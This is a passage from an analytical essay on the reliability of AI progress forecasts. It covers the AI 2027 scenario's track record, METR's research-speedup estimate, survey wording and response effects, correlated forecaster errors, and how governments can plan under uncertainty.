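The first two figures average many predictions with very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the real score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. How to average such results is a matter of judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, or 84% for the median, though they consider this a worse guide. Changing the method moved the figure at least as much as five months of new data did.

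The scenario has AI advance from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress since its publication in April 2025 runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, that advance would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

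The November figure covers only AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, which is the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion and the hardest to grade. In February, the group had put the same quantity behind the scenario's schedule. Some of the swing is probably real, since METR's evidence suggests that AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026. But some of it may come from how the group estimated the quantity. The February result was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and the November result was ahead because the group relied on METR's central estimate, which could be well off.

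METR's estimate surprised even people who expected fast progress. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's report. Under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance.

The model now deserves less trust, although a model that makes dozens of predictions should see a few 4% events. Suppose somebody was 90% confident in the model, and thought a speedup this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Seeing the speedup should cut their confidence to about 55%. The drop should be smaller if they doubt METR's estimate, because the speedup may not have been that large.

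The same group published a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred, and then a model that predicted slower progress. Erring in both directions is better than always erring in one, but it leaves no simple correction to apply to the group's next forecast.

### How wording changes the answer

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating all occupations (2116) was about 70 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task (2047). An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the gap surprising.

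Respondents were asked when automation would become feasible, not when employers would adopt it, and were supposed to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as partly a forecast of deployment, which would make the gap reasonable, but the wording probably explains a large part of the gap. One possible reason is that respondents first gave dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought specific obstacles to mind.

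The gap also appeared in an earlier edition of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that researchers put the automation of all occupations much later, with a 50% chance of it happening within 122 years.

Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the answer as "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Most people don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind, and the form of the question largely determined their answers.

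The published date in a survey like AI Impacts' is also calculated from the answers rather than given by any respondent. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, explains that both steps involve judgment. If three researchers were certain of 2035, 2050 and 2150 respectively, averaging their probabilities for each year would give a 50% date of 2050, while averaging their dates would give 2078.

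Forecasters also tended to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were asked, according to an analysis of past predictions cited by Sarma and colleagues. The analysis used limited data, but newer surveys fit the pattern. In 2023, AI researchers put the date for machines that beat people at every task 24 years away, and in 2026 the panel put AGI the same distance away.

### Who answers, and whom they listen to

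About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, compared with 21% in the first edition of the survey. Nobody knows whether the people who reply think like those who don't, and if they think differently, the results could be misleading. Suppose 60% of those who reply expect an intelligence explosion, but only 40% of the others do. With a 15% response rate, the survey result would be 60%, when the true figure for everyone invited is 43%.

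People who think the subject is important are probably more likely to take such a survey. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's study came mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected human-level machines by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that these would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their benchmark forecasts were still good. Self-selection is a bigger problem for opinions about the distant future, because no one can check them against events for decades.

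AI companies have an interest in predicting powerful AI soon, since it attracts investors and staff. Their spending may not be independent evidence that they believe these predictions. Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest investors are often the companies that make the boldest predictions, and that a company may spend mainly because it is afraid of falling behind. Even so, in Todd's comparison, company leaders came closer than most forecasters, and things they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Todd calls this only a little too optimistic, though 18 months is three times as long as predicted.

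Forecasters also read one another's work and take it seriously, which is sensible but makes their agreement less informative. In January, Planned Obsolescence gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress, said this seemed high. After February's results, Planned Obsolescence said the figure felt about right "again", which suggests that their reaction had some influence.

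Suppose 25 forecasters each miss by ten percentage points on average, and their errors are unrelated. Their combined forecast will typically miss by about two points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they use the same data and trust the same people, it will typically miss by about seven, and adding more forecasters will barely reduce that. Many of the forecasts that shifted to earlier dates in November 2026 did so because of the same METR report, so an error in that report would affect all of them.

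### Do good AI forecasters understand politics?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market), Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations under conditions that are disappearing. They did well by trusting trend lines even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction. But what happens next will depend more and more on politics, the economy and culture, where there is often no trend line to extend.

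Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He also predicted a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, but neither happened as he expected. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

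Other records support this only in part. Epoch AI's forecasters did well on benchmarks but overestimated public concern about technology threefold. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, giving half credit for near misses. It scored 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, but the 38% comes from four predictions, and it scored 67% on policy. Policy and geopolitics together come to 5.5 out of 10, compared with 10 out of 16 for research, and that difference could easily be luck.

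Kokotajlo's record may also have a simpler explanation. Most of the misses on Nardo's list are predictions of large changes that didn't happen. Someone who expects dramatic change will tend to be right about areas that are changing fast and wrong about areas that aren't, without understanding one better than the other. If AI politics is now starting to move quickly, as Nardo believes, expecting dramatic change might lead to more accurate forecasts than it used to.

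Nardo also considers it significant that *AI 2027* gives wide ranges of dates, while the 2021 essay told a single story about a more distant future. This is weaker evidence, because admitting uncertainty can be a sign of better forecasting.

The argument matters most when forecasters turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an overall one. Somebody with an excellent record of predicting benchmark results hasn't shown that they can predict whether Congress will make companies wait 90 days between models, or whether China would agree to do the same. Part of the technical question has the same problem, because trend lines can suggest when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, but whether progress then accelerates depends on a feedback loop that has never run at full strength.

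### What the numbers are good for

The forecasts are more useful for comparison than as precise probabilities, because a flaw in the wording affects everyone who answers the same question.

Changes over time are informative for the same reason, as long as the respondents stay the same. AI researchers' predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023, so some of the change could come from asking different people.

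Planning often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage in an intelligence explosion. Ignoring everything else, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above 5%, so Kokotajlo and Erdil should both support it. If the preparations cost $8 billion, they would be worthwhile only above 40%, and their disagreement would matter a great deal. A government can therefore start with the cheap measures without first resolving that disagreement.

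Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them change their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate of the share that Claude led was 26% in August 2026. Leading work under supervision is not quite the same as automating it, but a government that adopted this trigger would want its plans ready soon.
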